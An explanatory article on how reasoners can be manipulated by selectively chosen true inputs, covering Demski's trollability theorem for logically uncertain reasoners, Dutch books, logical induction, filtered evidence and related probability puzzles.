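# Can reasoning agents be manipulated through repeated inputs or by other reasoners?

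## What does it mean to manipulate a reasoner?

A reasoner is any system that holds beliefs or chooses actions and revises them as inputs arrive. Examples include a person, a betting market and a program that sets prices. Manipulating a reasoner means, roughly, choosing its inputs so that it ends up believing or doing what the manipulator wants. Logicians, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about when this is possible. Much of the logical work comes from Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, who study reasoners that are unsure about mathematics.

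Suppose a mathematician thinks the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2 (as 11 and 13 do), is probably true. A colleague who wants her to doubt it picks a correct theorem for her to read each morning, usually one showing that the conjecture would imply something she finds hard to believe. She checks every line of the proof, finds no mistake, and lowers her confidence a little, which is a sensible response to each theorem taken alone. After some months she thinks the conjecture is probably false, though everything she has learned is true and the conjecture may be true as well. Such a colleague is usually called a troll, an adversary who tells a reasoner only true things but chooses which ones, and in what order, to move its beliefs.

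The term "manipulation" also covers cases unlike this one, and a reasoner may be safe from one kind but very vulnerable to another.

The troll moves beliefs at will. He controls the selection and order of true statements and nothing else. He has to know roughly what his target believes, since the useful theorem is the one she doesn't expect, and he needs a supply of proofs that she hasn't seen. The harm is that her confidence ends up wherever he wants it and no longer carries any information about whether the conjecture is true. She may never lose a penny by it. (How far he can go is the subject of a theorem about trolls, and for a large class of reasoners the answer is: as far as he likes.)

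A bookmaker doesn't care what a reasoner believes, as long as she will bet on it. He controls which bets to offer, on which side and for how much. He needs to know her stated probabilities and some fact or pattern that they fail to reflect. The harm is that she loses money, or whatever stands in for it, by accepting bets that each look fair to her but together lose. This can happen without any change in her beliefs.

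Another form of manipulation steers a learner's choices over many rounds. Suppose a shop's ordering program buys one crate a week from whichever of two suppliers has had the lower average price so far. One supplier always charges $10. The other charges $6 for fifty weeks and then $14, and the program stays with it for fifty more weeks, until its average price reaches $10. The second supplier controlled only its own prices, but it had to know or guess how the program turns past prices into orders. Whether the shop was harmed depends on the comparison. It paid $14 for fifty weeks when it could have paid $10, and switching in week 51 would have cut its total spending from $1,000 to $800. But the steady supplier would also have charged $1,000 over the hundred weeks, so the shop's regret, which compares a learner with the best single action in hindsight, was zero. Economists also measure the adversary's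 success by whether it earns its Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy when the other player responds as well as possible.

"Adversarial example" is a related term in machine learning for an input that someone has chosen to make a model err. In the standard case, from 2014, researchers at Google took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier had labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with near certainty. This doesn't quite fit any of the three senses above, because the classifier was a fixed function that didn't revise beliefs, place bets or play repeated rounds. An attacker of this sort controls the input itself, within small limits, and needs either access to the model's internals or many tries. It would take a separate argument to show whether theorems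 about trolls and bookmakers apply to such a case.

### Evidence, and evidence that someone picked

A reasoner ought to change its mind when it reads a proof. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall in *Logical Induction* that this result tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, though nobody had manipulated them.

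It is harder to say how much it should have raised their credence. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with the statistician Weijie Su, reports that other mathematicians later lowered the bound to 246 in 2014, and that Su announced a bound of 186 in September 2026, with an AI model supplying key steps. Proving the conjecture requires a bound of 2. Someone who heard only the series 70 million, 246, 186 might conclude that a proof was close. Su said it is still far off because the known methods run into a structural obstacle before they reach 2, and finer calculation alone can't be expected to remove it. A friend would mention both the series and the obstacle, while a troll who wanted confidence to rise would mention only the series.

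Philosophers have trouble drawing this line in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and some that combine these. The troll fits all of them awkwardly, because his target reasons the whole time, nobody pressures her, and every statement she accepts from him is true. But the entry also raises the worry that someone may manipulate purely by choosing which information to present. Moti Gorin's definition, also in the entry, fits the troll rather well because it covers influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target's rationality stays intact. The troll's lessons lead to the same conclusion whether or not the conjecture is true, whereas an honest teacher's would tend to come out differently if it were false.

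Some arithmetic makes the difference visible. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. On seeing evidence, a Bayesian reasoner (one who follows Bayes' theorem) multiplies the odds by a single number:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

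Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and the reasoner gives the two possibilities even odds. Someone tosses it a hundred times and reveals ten of the results, all heads. If he picked the ten at random, each head multiplies the odds of a biased coin by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and ten heads raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1. If he had decided beforehand to reveal only ten heads, he could almost certainly have done so with either coin, so the reasoner should stay at about even odds. True evidence that someone selected before the reasoner saw it is called filtered evidence, and it can mislead a reasoner who treats it as a random sample.

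Proofs change the odds in the same way. In 1923 Hardy and Littlewood made two conjectures about primes. The first, a much stronger relative of the twin prime conjecture, predicts how often given patterns of primes occur. The second is that no stretch of whole numbers further along contains more primes than the stretch of the same length that starts at 1. In the 1970s Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two can't both be true. Imagine a mathematician of the time who gave the first conjecture even odds and thought that, if it was true, the second had a 50% chance of being true too. The theorem rules out half of the cases in which the first conjecture holds and none of those in which it fails, so her odds for it fall from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of one third. Her odds change because she has learned that the conjecture has a consequence she hadn't noticed, even though she has learned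 nothing about the physical world and no one has told her that the conjecture is false.

### Uncertainty about what follows

Textbook probability theory doesn't allow for that last update. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case we can only find out by looking. Or we might not have worked out what the program computes, for example whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, which we can settle by thinking alone. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts.

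The rules of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it is a mathematical truth, so everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. But 10% seems a far better probability for a person who hasn't done the calculation.

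An agent with inconsistent probabilities can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives an example. An agent assigns probability 0.51 to both a sentence and its negation, so she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the sentence is true and 51 cents for one worth $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.02 and gets back $1 either way, a loss of two cents.

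The example illustrates a general theorem. If someone's betting odds break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. *Dutch Book Arguments*, the longer main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how to construct these bets. Roughly, the converse also holds, so if the odds obey the axioms, no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Probabilities are coherent if they follow a stated set of logical rules like these, such as the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1.

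If the axioms require probability 1 for every mathematical truth, our 10% on the digit breaks them. Suppose a bookmaker has run the calculation. If the digit isn't 7, he sells the reasoner a $1 ticket on "it is a 7" for ten cents. If it is 7, he buys the same ticket from her for ten cents. She loses either way, and he takes no risk. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, repeat the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bookmaker running a classical Dutch book needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

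Calling her irrational for this would be odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that when an agent has no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth, a confidence of one half looks more reasonable than certainty, though only certainty is safe from the bookmaker. She may also refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker who knows the relevant fact. So losing once to a better-informed opponent is a poor test of whether a limited reasoner reasons well, and calling it manipulation seems a stretch.

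A weaker test is whether anyone can keep winning against the reasoner indefinitely. In Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 paper, an opponent exploits a reasoner by making unlimited gains from its stated probabilities over time while risking only a limited loss. A single gain of ten cents on a digit of π doesn't qualify. An agent that prices every sentence and its negation at 51 cents each, day after day, is exploited because an opponent can gain two cents a day from it forever. The paper also limits the opponent to strategies that a program can calculate reasonably fast. A logical inductor is a computable process that prices logical sentences so that no such opponent can exploit it.

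### What no program can sort

We can't avoid these problems by building a reasoner with no logical uncertainty about arithmetic, because no such reasoner is computable. The troll exploits the same fact that makes it uncomputable.

A quantity is computable if a program that always finishes can calculate it to any desired accuracy, however long that takes. For example, π is computable because a program can calculate as many of its digits as we want. A reasoner is computable if all its probabilities are computable. This restriction is mild because nobody can run a reasoner that isn't computable.

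The usual formal system for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. *Incompleteness* (Pitassi and Cook, 2014), a set of course notes, defines PA as everything that follows from those axioms. A theorem is a sentence that PA proves, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and an anti-theorem is a sentence whose negation PA proves, such as 2 + 2 = 5. A sentence that is neither is undecidable. A famous example is the sentence that expresses PA's own consistency. Assuming that PA proves only truths, it can't prove this sentence, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it can't refute it either.

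A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually print every theorem of PA. But if neither a sentence nor its negation has appeared after a billion steps, we can't tell from the output whether one of them will appear later or the sentence is undecidable, in which case neither ever will.

Even an easier task is impossible. The program must sort every sentence into a "yes" pile or a "no" pile, with all theorems in the yes pile and all anti-theorems in the no pile. It can put undecidable sentences in either. No program that always halts can do this, so logicians call the set of theorems and the set of anti-theorems recursively inseparable.

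The proof is short, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Lemma* gives a version of it for a weaker system called Q. Suppose someone has written such a sorting program. We can use Gödel's technique to write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "the sorting program puts G on the no pile". We then run the program on G.

- If G lands on the yes pile, PA can follow the run step by step and prove that it landed there. That refutes G, so the yes pile contains an anti-theorem.
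- If G lands on the no pile, PA can follow that run too, and this proves G. Now the no pile contains a theorem.

Either way, the program has misfiled a sentence. Since PA proves and refutes everything that Q does, a sorter for PA would also be a sorter for Q, so the result also holds for PA, provided PA is consistent.

Suppose that a computable reasoner gave every theorem of PA probability 1 and every anti-theorem probability 0. We could then write a sorting program that calculates the reasoner's probability for a sentence to within 0.1 and puts the sentence on the yes pile if the result is above one half. The program would always finish and never put a theorem or anti-theorem on the wrong pile, which we have just seen is impossible. More computing power would not help, because the argument applies to every program that always finishes.

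The same argument gives a more specific result. Take a computable reasoner that at least keeps the probabilities of a sentence and its negation summing to 1, a rule that a program can follow. The sorting program built from it must put some theorem on the no pile or some anti-theorem on the yes pile. In the first case, the reasoner gives that theorem a probability of at most 0.6. In the second, the negation of the anti-theorem is a theorem with a probability of at most 0.6. If we calculate more finely, we get theorems whose probability is at most slightly above one half. Showing the reasoner a few proofs doesn't fix this, since a computable reasoner that updates on a few more theorems is still computable, and the argument applies again. At every stage, the reasoner gives some provable sentence a probability at most slightly above one half, and a troll who has found the proof can choose when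 to show it to the reasoner.

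## Can true statements alone drive a reasoner's beliefs up and down?

True statements alone can drive a reasoner's beliefs up and down if the reasoner is a program that treats proofs the way a Bayesian treats any other evidence. Demski proved this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an online post published by May 2016. He models the mathematician as a computable set of probabilities. Someone who chooses which proofs to show her can push her confidence in a conjecture as close to 0 or 1 as they like, as long as nobody has settled the conjecture.

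Hensley and Richards's theorem about primes is a mild example of the effect. Another example is the axiom of choice, which states, roughly, that given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each, even without a rule for picking. The axiom sounds harmless, but Banach and Tarski showed that it lets one cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that a person who learns this may come to doubt the axiom.

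A troll needs an endless supply of such surprises. It has one against any computable reasoner, because there are always more theorems that the reasoner doesn't recognise. The surprises don't have to be about the conjecture.

### The short proof

Demski gives two versions of the theorem and credits the simpler proof mainly to Garrabrant. It assumes that the reasoner's probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent. Propositional coherence means that they respect the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", so that, for instance, P(x) equals P(x and t) plus P(x and not t). It also assumes that no theorem of PA has probability zero, since a reasoner can't update on something it has ruled out. When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence, it discards every case in which the sentence is false and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

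Propositional coherence is a weak requirement. A program can check it with truth tables, which account for how sentences combine but not for their internal structure. "Every number x equals itself" and "every number y equals itself" could therefore count as unrelated.

Suppose the troll wants to lower the probability of some sentence x, which is currently strictly between 0 and 1. He looks for a theorem t whose probability given x, P(t|x), is at most 1/2. Such a theorem always exists. The sorting argument showed that every computable reasoner of this kind gives some theorem a probability of at most 0.6. The same argument applies to the reasoner's probabilities given x, so some theorem t1 has a probability of at most 0.6 given x. It also applies to the probabilities given both x and t1, so another theorem, t2, has a probability of at most 0.6 given both. Then "t1 and t2" is itself a theorem,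 with a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 given x. The troll can therefore find a suitable t by listing theorems and calculating P(t|x) for each until one is below 1/2.

He doesn't show the reasoner t, however. He shows it "if x then t", which is also a theorem, since anything implies a theorem. This sentence is false in only one kind of case, where x is true and t is false, so those are the cases the reasoner discards. Every case in which x is false survives. The new odds of x are therefore

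P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t|x) × P(x) / P(not x)

The update has multiplied the old odds by P(t|x), which at least halves them.

For example, let P(x) be 0.5 and P(t|x) be 0.4.

| Case | Before | After a proof of "if x then t" |
|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| x true, t false | 0.3 | 0 |
| x false | 0.5 | 5/7 |

One true statement has taken x from 1/2 to 2/7, or about 29%.

The troll can lower the reasoner's probability for x even if t has nothing to do with x. Suppose the reasoner gives t a probability of 0.4 whether or not x is true. If the troll showed it t, the reasoner would rule out the same fraction of the cases where x is true as of the cases where x is false, and x would stay at 0.5. The troll knows t but instead shows it the weaker statement that x implies t. This rules out only cases where x is true, so the probability of x falls.

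To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers that of "not x" in the same way. He finds a theorem t with P(t|not x) at most 1/2 and proves "if not x then t". This is equivalent to "if not t then x", where "not t" is an anti-theorem. The reasoner then rules out the cases where x and t are both false, which at least doubles the odds of x. In the example, a theorem with P(t|not x) = 0.4 would take x from 2/7 back to 1/2.

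After each update the reasoner is still computable and coherent and still gives no theorem probability zero, so the same argument applies again and the troll never runs out of theorems to use. If each step halves the odds of x, ten steps take them from even to 1:1024, a probability just under 0.1%. Twenty steps that each double the odds then take them to 1024:1, just over 99.9%. The troll can repeat this as often as he likes if x is undecidable and the reasoner gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA.

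### A troll who doesn't know his target

The colleague who swayed the twin prime enthusiast had to know roughly what she believed. Demski's *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016) shows that a patient troll doesn't need this knowledge.

Suppose the troll just lists the theorems of PA in some order, t1, t2, t3 and so on, and proves "if x then t1", then "if x then t2", without ever looking at the reasoner's probabilities. Given x, learning "if x then t" is the same as learning t. The factors from the separate updates therefore multiply into a single one, and after n steps

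new odds of x = old odds of x × P(t1 and t2 and … and tn | x)

The last factor can only fall or stay the same. If it levelled off above zero, the reasoner would be giving some positive probability, given x, to all the theorems of PA being true together. A program could then use the reasoner to go through all sentences in order, toss a coin for each one, weighted by the reasoner's probability given x and the results so far, and write down either the sentence or its negation. With positive probability, this would produce a complete and consistent extension of PA, a list that decides every arithmetical sentence and contains every theorem. But no program can do that with positive probability, even using coin tosses. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) includes the completions of PA among its examples of infinite objects that computations with random choices have no positive chance of producing. So the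 factor must go to zero, and so must the odds of x.

The individual steps can be very small. If they multiply the odds by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, 99 steps turn even odds into 1:100, although the last step changes them by only one per cent. If the steps shrink faster, as in 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product never falls below one half, so the troll can never do more than halve the odds. Demski's argument shows that a troll who goes through every theorem is never limited in this way. The threshold of one half in the short proof therefore affects only the speed of the trolling, as a commenter on Demski's *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* (2018) also pointed out.

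### Learning that a proof exists

Demski's own version is about a reasoner that updates on the claim that t is provable rather than on t itself. He had proposed this design in an earlier post, *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. A program that reasons about mathematics usually has a built-in theorem-prover and may also see proofs that another computer has found, and Demski wanted it to treat both sources alike. If "PA proves t" is an ordinary fact about the world, the reasoner can learn it from either source and apply Bayes' theorem as usual. He also hoped that such a reasoner would approve in advance of how it would change its mind.

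Logicians write □t for "PA proves t" and ◊x for "PA doesn't refute x", meaning that □(not x) is false. The design only works if the reasoner believes that whatever PA proves is true, or "if □t then t". PA can't prove this about itself in general. GL, the standard provability logic, covers what PA can prove about its own proofs, so a reasoner built on GL might learn that t is provable and still believe that t is false. Demski therefore used a stronger logic, GLS, which covers what is true about provability in PA and includes "if □t then t". A reasoner is GLS-coherent if its probabilities are consistent with GLS. A program can check whether any finite set of sentences is consistent with GLS, so GLS-coherence, unlike full coherence with PA, doesn't conflict with computability.

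He also showed how to build one. The method draws sentences at random, one after another, and keeps each one that GLS allows alongside those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is eventually kept. A program can calculate this to any accuracy because, with probability 1, the process eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation. Demski left open whether the beliefs of such a reasoner would settle down as it read more proofs, a question he later answered with the trolling theorem.

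The proof has the same shape as before, but now the troll moves the odds of ◊x. He has the reasoner update on □(if x then t), where t is again a theorem. If PA refutes x, then it proves "if x then t" for every t, so the update discards none of the cases in which ◊x is false. This gives

new odds of ◊x = old odds of ◊x × P(□(if x then t) | ◊x)

The last factor has to be one half or less for some theorem t, and the sorting argument delivers this too. If PA doesn't refute x, it can't prove both "if x then t" and "if x then not t", so the probabilities of those two claims, given ◊x, sum to at most 1. If the factor were comfortably above one half for every theorem, it would be comfortably below for every anti-theorem, and we would have a sorting program. (Demski goes through a lemma about ◊t instead, and one inequality in its proof seems to point the wrong way. "PA doesn't refute t" is a weaker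 claim than "PA proves t", so it is at least as probable, and he needs it to be at most as probable. The direct argument doesn't need the lemma.)

Because the reasoner believes that provable sentences are true, it can't consider x more likely than ◊x, the statement that PA doesn't refute x. When the probability of ◊x goes down, the probability of x has to go down too. To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers the probability that PA doesn't refute "not x", which is the same as raising the probability that PA proves x.

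In the simpler version, the troll can move the reasoner's belief in any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Here he can lower belief in x only if the reasoner is unsure whether PA refutes x, and raise it only if the reasoner is unsure whether PA proves x. If a reasoner were already certain that PA could do neither, this method wouldn't change its belief in x. Demski therefore calls updating on theorems directly "a little worse", and wonders whether other small changes might help more.

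### Beliefs that never settle

Demski's last theorem about GLS-coherent reasoners shows that the swings can continue forever. Given any sequence of theorems that such a reasoner was going to learn anyway, the troll can insert extra theorems between them so that the reasoner's probabilities for some sentences never converge.

Demski needs sentences for which the reasoner never assigns probability zero to PA proving them or to PA refuting them. Suppose there were none. Then for every sentence, one of those two probabilities would eventually reach zero. With Demski's prior, a program could detect when this happened and put the sentence on the no pile if the probability of proof had reached zero, or on the yes pile if the probability of refutation had. Since the reasoner never gives probability zero to a theorem being provable, the program would always finish and never make a mistake, but no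 program can sort the sentences this way.

So some sentences stay open forever, and the troll works on those in rounds. In the nth round, he takes the first n open sentences and pushes the probability of each down and then up, further than in the round before. The upward run has to be longer than the downward one, as in the example above, where twenty steps up followed ten down. Otherwise it would only return each probability to where it started. Each probability therefore comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, again and again.

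This is consistent with the familiar result that a Bayesian who keeps receiving evidence will, with probability 1, see her probabilities settle down. That probability is her own, so she is certain in advance that her beliefs will settle, but this is guaranteed only if she gave positive probability to what actually happens. As we saw with the patient troll, a computable reasoner gives probability zero to all of PA's theorems being true together. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that its beliefs will settle as it reads the theorems, even though it thought each one possible.

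### Does it matter for sentences that someone will settle?

Demski points out that the step that halves the odds works on any sentence x the reasoner is unsure of, not only on undecidable ones. Even if PA proves x, a troll can move the reasoner's probability for x until someone shows the reasoner a proof. The probability then goes to 1, and no troll can move it again. Demski makes this point in reply to an objection he raises himself, that beliefs about undecidable sentences matter little and that proofs settle the others.

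That can cost the reasoner money. Suppose PA proves x, but the shortest proof is long and only the troll has it. He drives the reasoner's odds on x from even down to 1:1024, then offers it a bet that pays $1 if x is false and loses $1,000 if x is true. At those odds the bet has an expected gain of about two cents, so a reasoner that cares only about expected money accepts. The troll then publishes the proof, and the reasoner loses $1,000.

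A commenter on Demski's post asked about a different way to avoid the problem. Suppose that whenever the theorem-prover finds a proof of "if x then t", it finds one of "if not x then t" immediately afterwards. The commenter wrote that the probability of x might still never settle but would stay within a certain range, which seemed good enough to them.

This works perfectly if t is equally likely with and without x. The two statements together amount to t, and the second update undoes the first. In general, though, the pair multiplies the odds of x by P(t|x) / P(t|not x), which needn't be 1. If t has a probability of 0.4 given x and 0.5 given "not x", each pair multiplies the odds by 0.8. Thirty such pairs take even odds to about 1:800, although the prover alternates strictly between the two sides. The prover would have to balance the effects of its proofs, not just their number, so it would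 have to look up the reasoner's probabilities before choosing each proof. One could perhaps build such a prover into a reasoner, but it wouldn't defend against a troll who chooses the proofs himself.

### Reasoners that mislead themselves

Demski worried less about outside trolls than about mathematicians "trolling themselves". A reasoner with its own theorem-prover has to look for proofs in some order, and some orders will mislead it just as a troll would. In the follow-up, he described the troll as merely a personification of a bad order of proofs inside the reasoner's own prover, and said he didn't yet know whether there was any order that would make its beliefs converge.

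A program could produce a bad order just by trying to refute x in the ordinary way, assuming x and deriving consequences to look for a contradiction. It records each consequence t as "if x then t", which is exactly the kind of statement the troll uses. Each one multiplies the odds of x by P(t|x), which is never more than 1, so no consequence can make x more likely. Every theorem is among the consequences of x, so if the program works through all of them and does nothing else, its confidence in x goes to zero, as it does for the patient troll's target, whether or not there is a contradiction to find. A second copy of the program that started by assuming "not x" would become nearly certain of x, even though both copies had seen only correct proofs.

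The blogger nostalgebraist (2017) found something similar while defending a long criticism of Bayesian reasoning. "California will be a US state in 2100" implies "the US will exist in 2100", and such implications can form long chains. nostalgebraist wrote a program that gives every sentence in a chain the same starting probability, treats the sentences as independent, and then updates on the fact that each implies the next. From a starting probability of 0.7, the last sentence rises to 0.95 in a chain of three, 0.99 in a chain of five and 0.99988 in a chain of ten. It also rises from a starting probability of one half, though more slowly. In a chain of ten, the implications then leave eleven equally likely patterns of true and false, and the last sentence is false in only one, so its probability rises to 10/11.

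Part of this comes from assuming at the start that the sentences are independent. Hardly anyone who considered the two sentences about California and the US would call them that, and nostalgebraist concedes that such a prior doesn't describe what we know at any time. Another participant in the discussion replied that this was filtered evidence, since somebody had picked a chain that leads to the sentence in question, and that a Bayesian should allow for the possibility of such selection. But nostalgebraist, like Demski, was concerned with reasoners that have no adversary. Even if logical facts arrive in a fair order, several that push a belief in the same direction will sometimes arrive together, unless something about the order prevents it. An unlucky reasoner can then be briefly but extremely confident for no good reason. It is hard to say how often this would happen to a sensibly designed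 reasoner, because neither the theorem nor the chains give a rate.

Demski asked whether any principles for choosing which proofs to look at next would keep a reasoner from misleading itself. He still hoped that beliefs would converge for some broad class of proof orders.

### Which assumption should go?

A reasoner that gave every theorem of PA probability 1 would be safe, because the troll could only show it things it was already certain of. However, such a reasoner wouldn't be computable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) work out how close to computable it could get. The best case is a program that keeps revising its estimate of each probability and converges to the right value, but never indicates how close the estimate is or whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that for finite beings this is as useless as having no program.

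They suggest a weaker requirement. The reasoner needn't know every theorem, but once it has learned A and "if A then B", it should be certain of B. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't prevent trolling, because any propositionally coherent reasoner that updates by Bayes' theorem already satisfies it, and Garrabrant's proof is about those reasoners.

Demski traces the problem to the combination of computable probabilities with Bayesian updating on proofs. When he published the theorem, he was reluctant to give up either. He thought that a reasoner that revised its mathematical beliefs some other way would disagree with its own future beliefs and want to rewrite itself to use Bayesian updating. It might well see that the rewrite would expose it to trolls and go ahead anyway, because it would expect to do better given its current beliefs. He called the result concerning but "not yet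 totally damning" for his approach.

By June 2016 he had changed his mind about much of this. He had conflated two ways a reasoner can endorse its future beliefs. It might expect them to equal its present probabilities conditional on whatever proof it will see, which is the Bayesian requirement. Or it might only expect that plans based on those beliefs will be good plans. In a strong form of this second kind of trust, a reasoner that learned its future self will give a sentence probability p would give it probability p now.

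Trusting one's future self is equivalent to updating on proofs by Bayes' theorem if the reasoner knows exactly how its future self will react to each proof. Usually it doesn't, since the future self may do calculations that the present self can't anticipate. Similarly, a person might have today's air pressure readings and be ready to believe tomorrow's forecast based on them, without knowing what probability of rain to derive from the readings herself. So a reasoner can trust its future self without updating on proofs by Bayes' theorem, which makes the main argument for accepting the risk of trolls much weaker.

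Demski also came to think that GLS coherence didn't do what he had designed it to do. His argument needed the reasoner to respond properly to learning that its future self had a proof of x. A GLS-coherent reasoner responds properly to □x, which is different because the reasoner can imagine its future self holding what looks like a proof of x when PA doesn't prove x. Fixing this would mean connecting the reasoner's own prover directly to its beliefs about □x, but then it would no longer treat its own proofs and other people's alike. Demski didn't think this was fatal, but he now judged that GLS coherence had given up nearly every other property people wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty to get a Bayesian update that might not be needed.

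*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) later showed that a reasoner can keep the Bayesian update. It presents a prior, due to Sam Eisenstat, to which the theorem does not apply because the prior also takes into account where each sentence appears in the sequence of proofs.

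## Does it help to understand or out-compute the manipulator?

The mathematician in the trolling theorem seems to make an obvious mistake by treating each proof as if she had found it by chance, when somebody picked it to change her mind. The standard advice is that when someone tells her X, she should update on the fact that this speaker chose to tell her X, and not on X alone. This works well for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, although whoever controls the evidence can still steer its decisions. The advice gives much less protection to a reasoner that we could run on a computer, which sometimes can't follow it at all.

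### Updating on what someone chose to say

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the problem with a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The law forbids him to lie but lets him leave things out. If the buyer updates on every true sign the arguer mentions, and the box has enough features for him to choose from, he can make her believe whatever he likes.

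We can measure her mistake with another of Yudkowsky's examples. A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Yudkowsky flips it ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. He argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how he chose which flips to report. Here are three speakers who could all have made that announcement.

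| What the speaker does | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picks those three flips beforehand and reports how they landed | 8:1 | 89% |
| Names three heads at random, if there are at least three | 1.4:1 | 59% |
| Names every head | 1:16 | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. The speaker who picked his flips beforehand tells the listener only that those three flips were heads. The speaker who was always going to name three heads tells her only that there were at least three, which happens 99.7% of the time with the coin that favors heads and 70% of the time with the other. The speaker who names every head also tells her that the seven flips he didn't mention were tails.

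A true statement in favour of a claim can be good evidence against it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* applies this idea to arguments, treating them as random draws from a bell curve whose centre depends on how strong the case is. A weak argument against someone's belief would normally weaken the belief a little. But if the speaker used the strongest argument he could find, a weak one suggests that there was nothing better, and the belief may rationally get stronger.

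The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one has $100,000 behind it and the others have nothing. She picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers to let her switch to door 3. Suppose the host always opens an empty door that the contestant hasn't picked, and chooses at random if there are two. Then he opens door 2 every time the money is behind door 3, but only half the time when it is behind door 1. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1, and she should switch. Many people update only on door 2 being empty, which would leave doors 1 and 3 equally likely.

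Yudkowsky compares this host with two others, and the contestant sees the same empty room in all three cases. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 really are equally likely. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, she should certainly stay with door 1.

This matters even when the speaker isn't trying to mislead anyone. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and says either "it's from 1 to 4" or "it's from 3 to 6", choosing at random when both are true. A naive listener who hears "from 1 to 4" gives each of those four numbers a probability of 1/4. But the speaker says this every time he rolls a 1 or a 2, and only half the time when he rolls a 3 or a 4. If the die is fair, the right probabilities are therefore 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

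Updating on the content alone gives the right answer only under a condition called "coarsening at random". For each possible report, the speaker must be equally likely to make it under every outcome it allows. In the die example, the speaker can't meet this condition. He has to say "from 1 to 4" when he rolls a 1, so he would also have to say it whenever he rolls a 3. But he has to say "from 3 to 6" when he rolls a 6, so he would have to say that whenever he rolls a 3 too.

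To do better, the listener has to know what the speaker would have said in every other case. *Updating Probabilities* calls this the speaker's protocol and points out that it is often far from clear. The rules of a game show may specify it. But to interpret a message from a military headquarters, the listener would have to consider everything headquarters could have said and when it would have said each thing, and she may not realise this until after the message arrives.

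Even a familiar speaker's intentions are sometimes hard to judge. An essay in Phenomenal World gives the example of someone who flips a fair coin, looks at it, and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." He may be giving a hint, trying to trick the listener, or expecting her to suspect a trick and exploiting her suspicion.

Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite error of dismissing every unwelcome argument because someone selected it. A person who cares about a dispute probably knows her own side's best arguments already. Hearing an argument from the other side therefore gives her no reason to think there is unseen evidence in her favour, and she should still give that argument some weight.

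### What an ideal reasoner gains

Suppose that a reasoner does follow the advice, with a correct model of the speaker and as much computing power as it needs. By its own reckoning, its average belief after hearing the speaker will then equal its belief beforehand. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky derives this from the rules of probability. If H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

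P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs the reasoner might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. If one of them is higher than P(H), the other has to be lower.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives an example with more than two outcomes. An analyst is unsure how often some process succeeds, and her best guess is half the time. She plans to watch two trials. Given her starting beliefs, she assigns probability 0.3 to no successes, 0.4 to one and 0.3 to two. Her best guess would then become 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, respectively. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 1/2, the same as her original guess.

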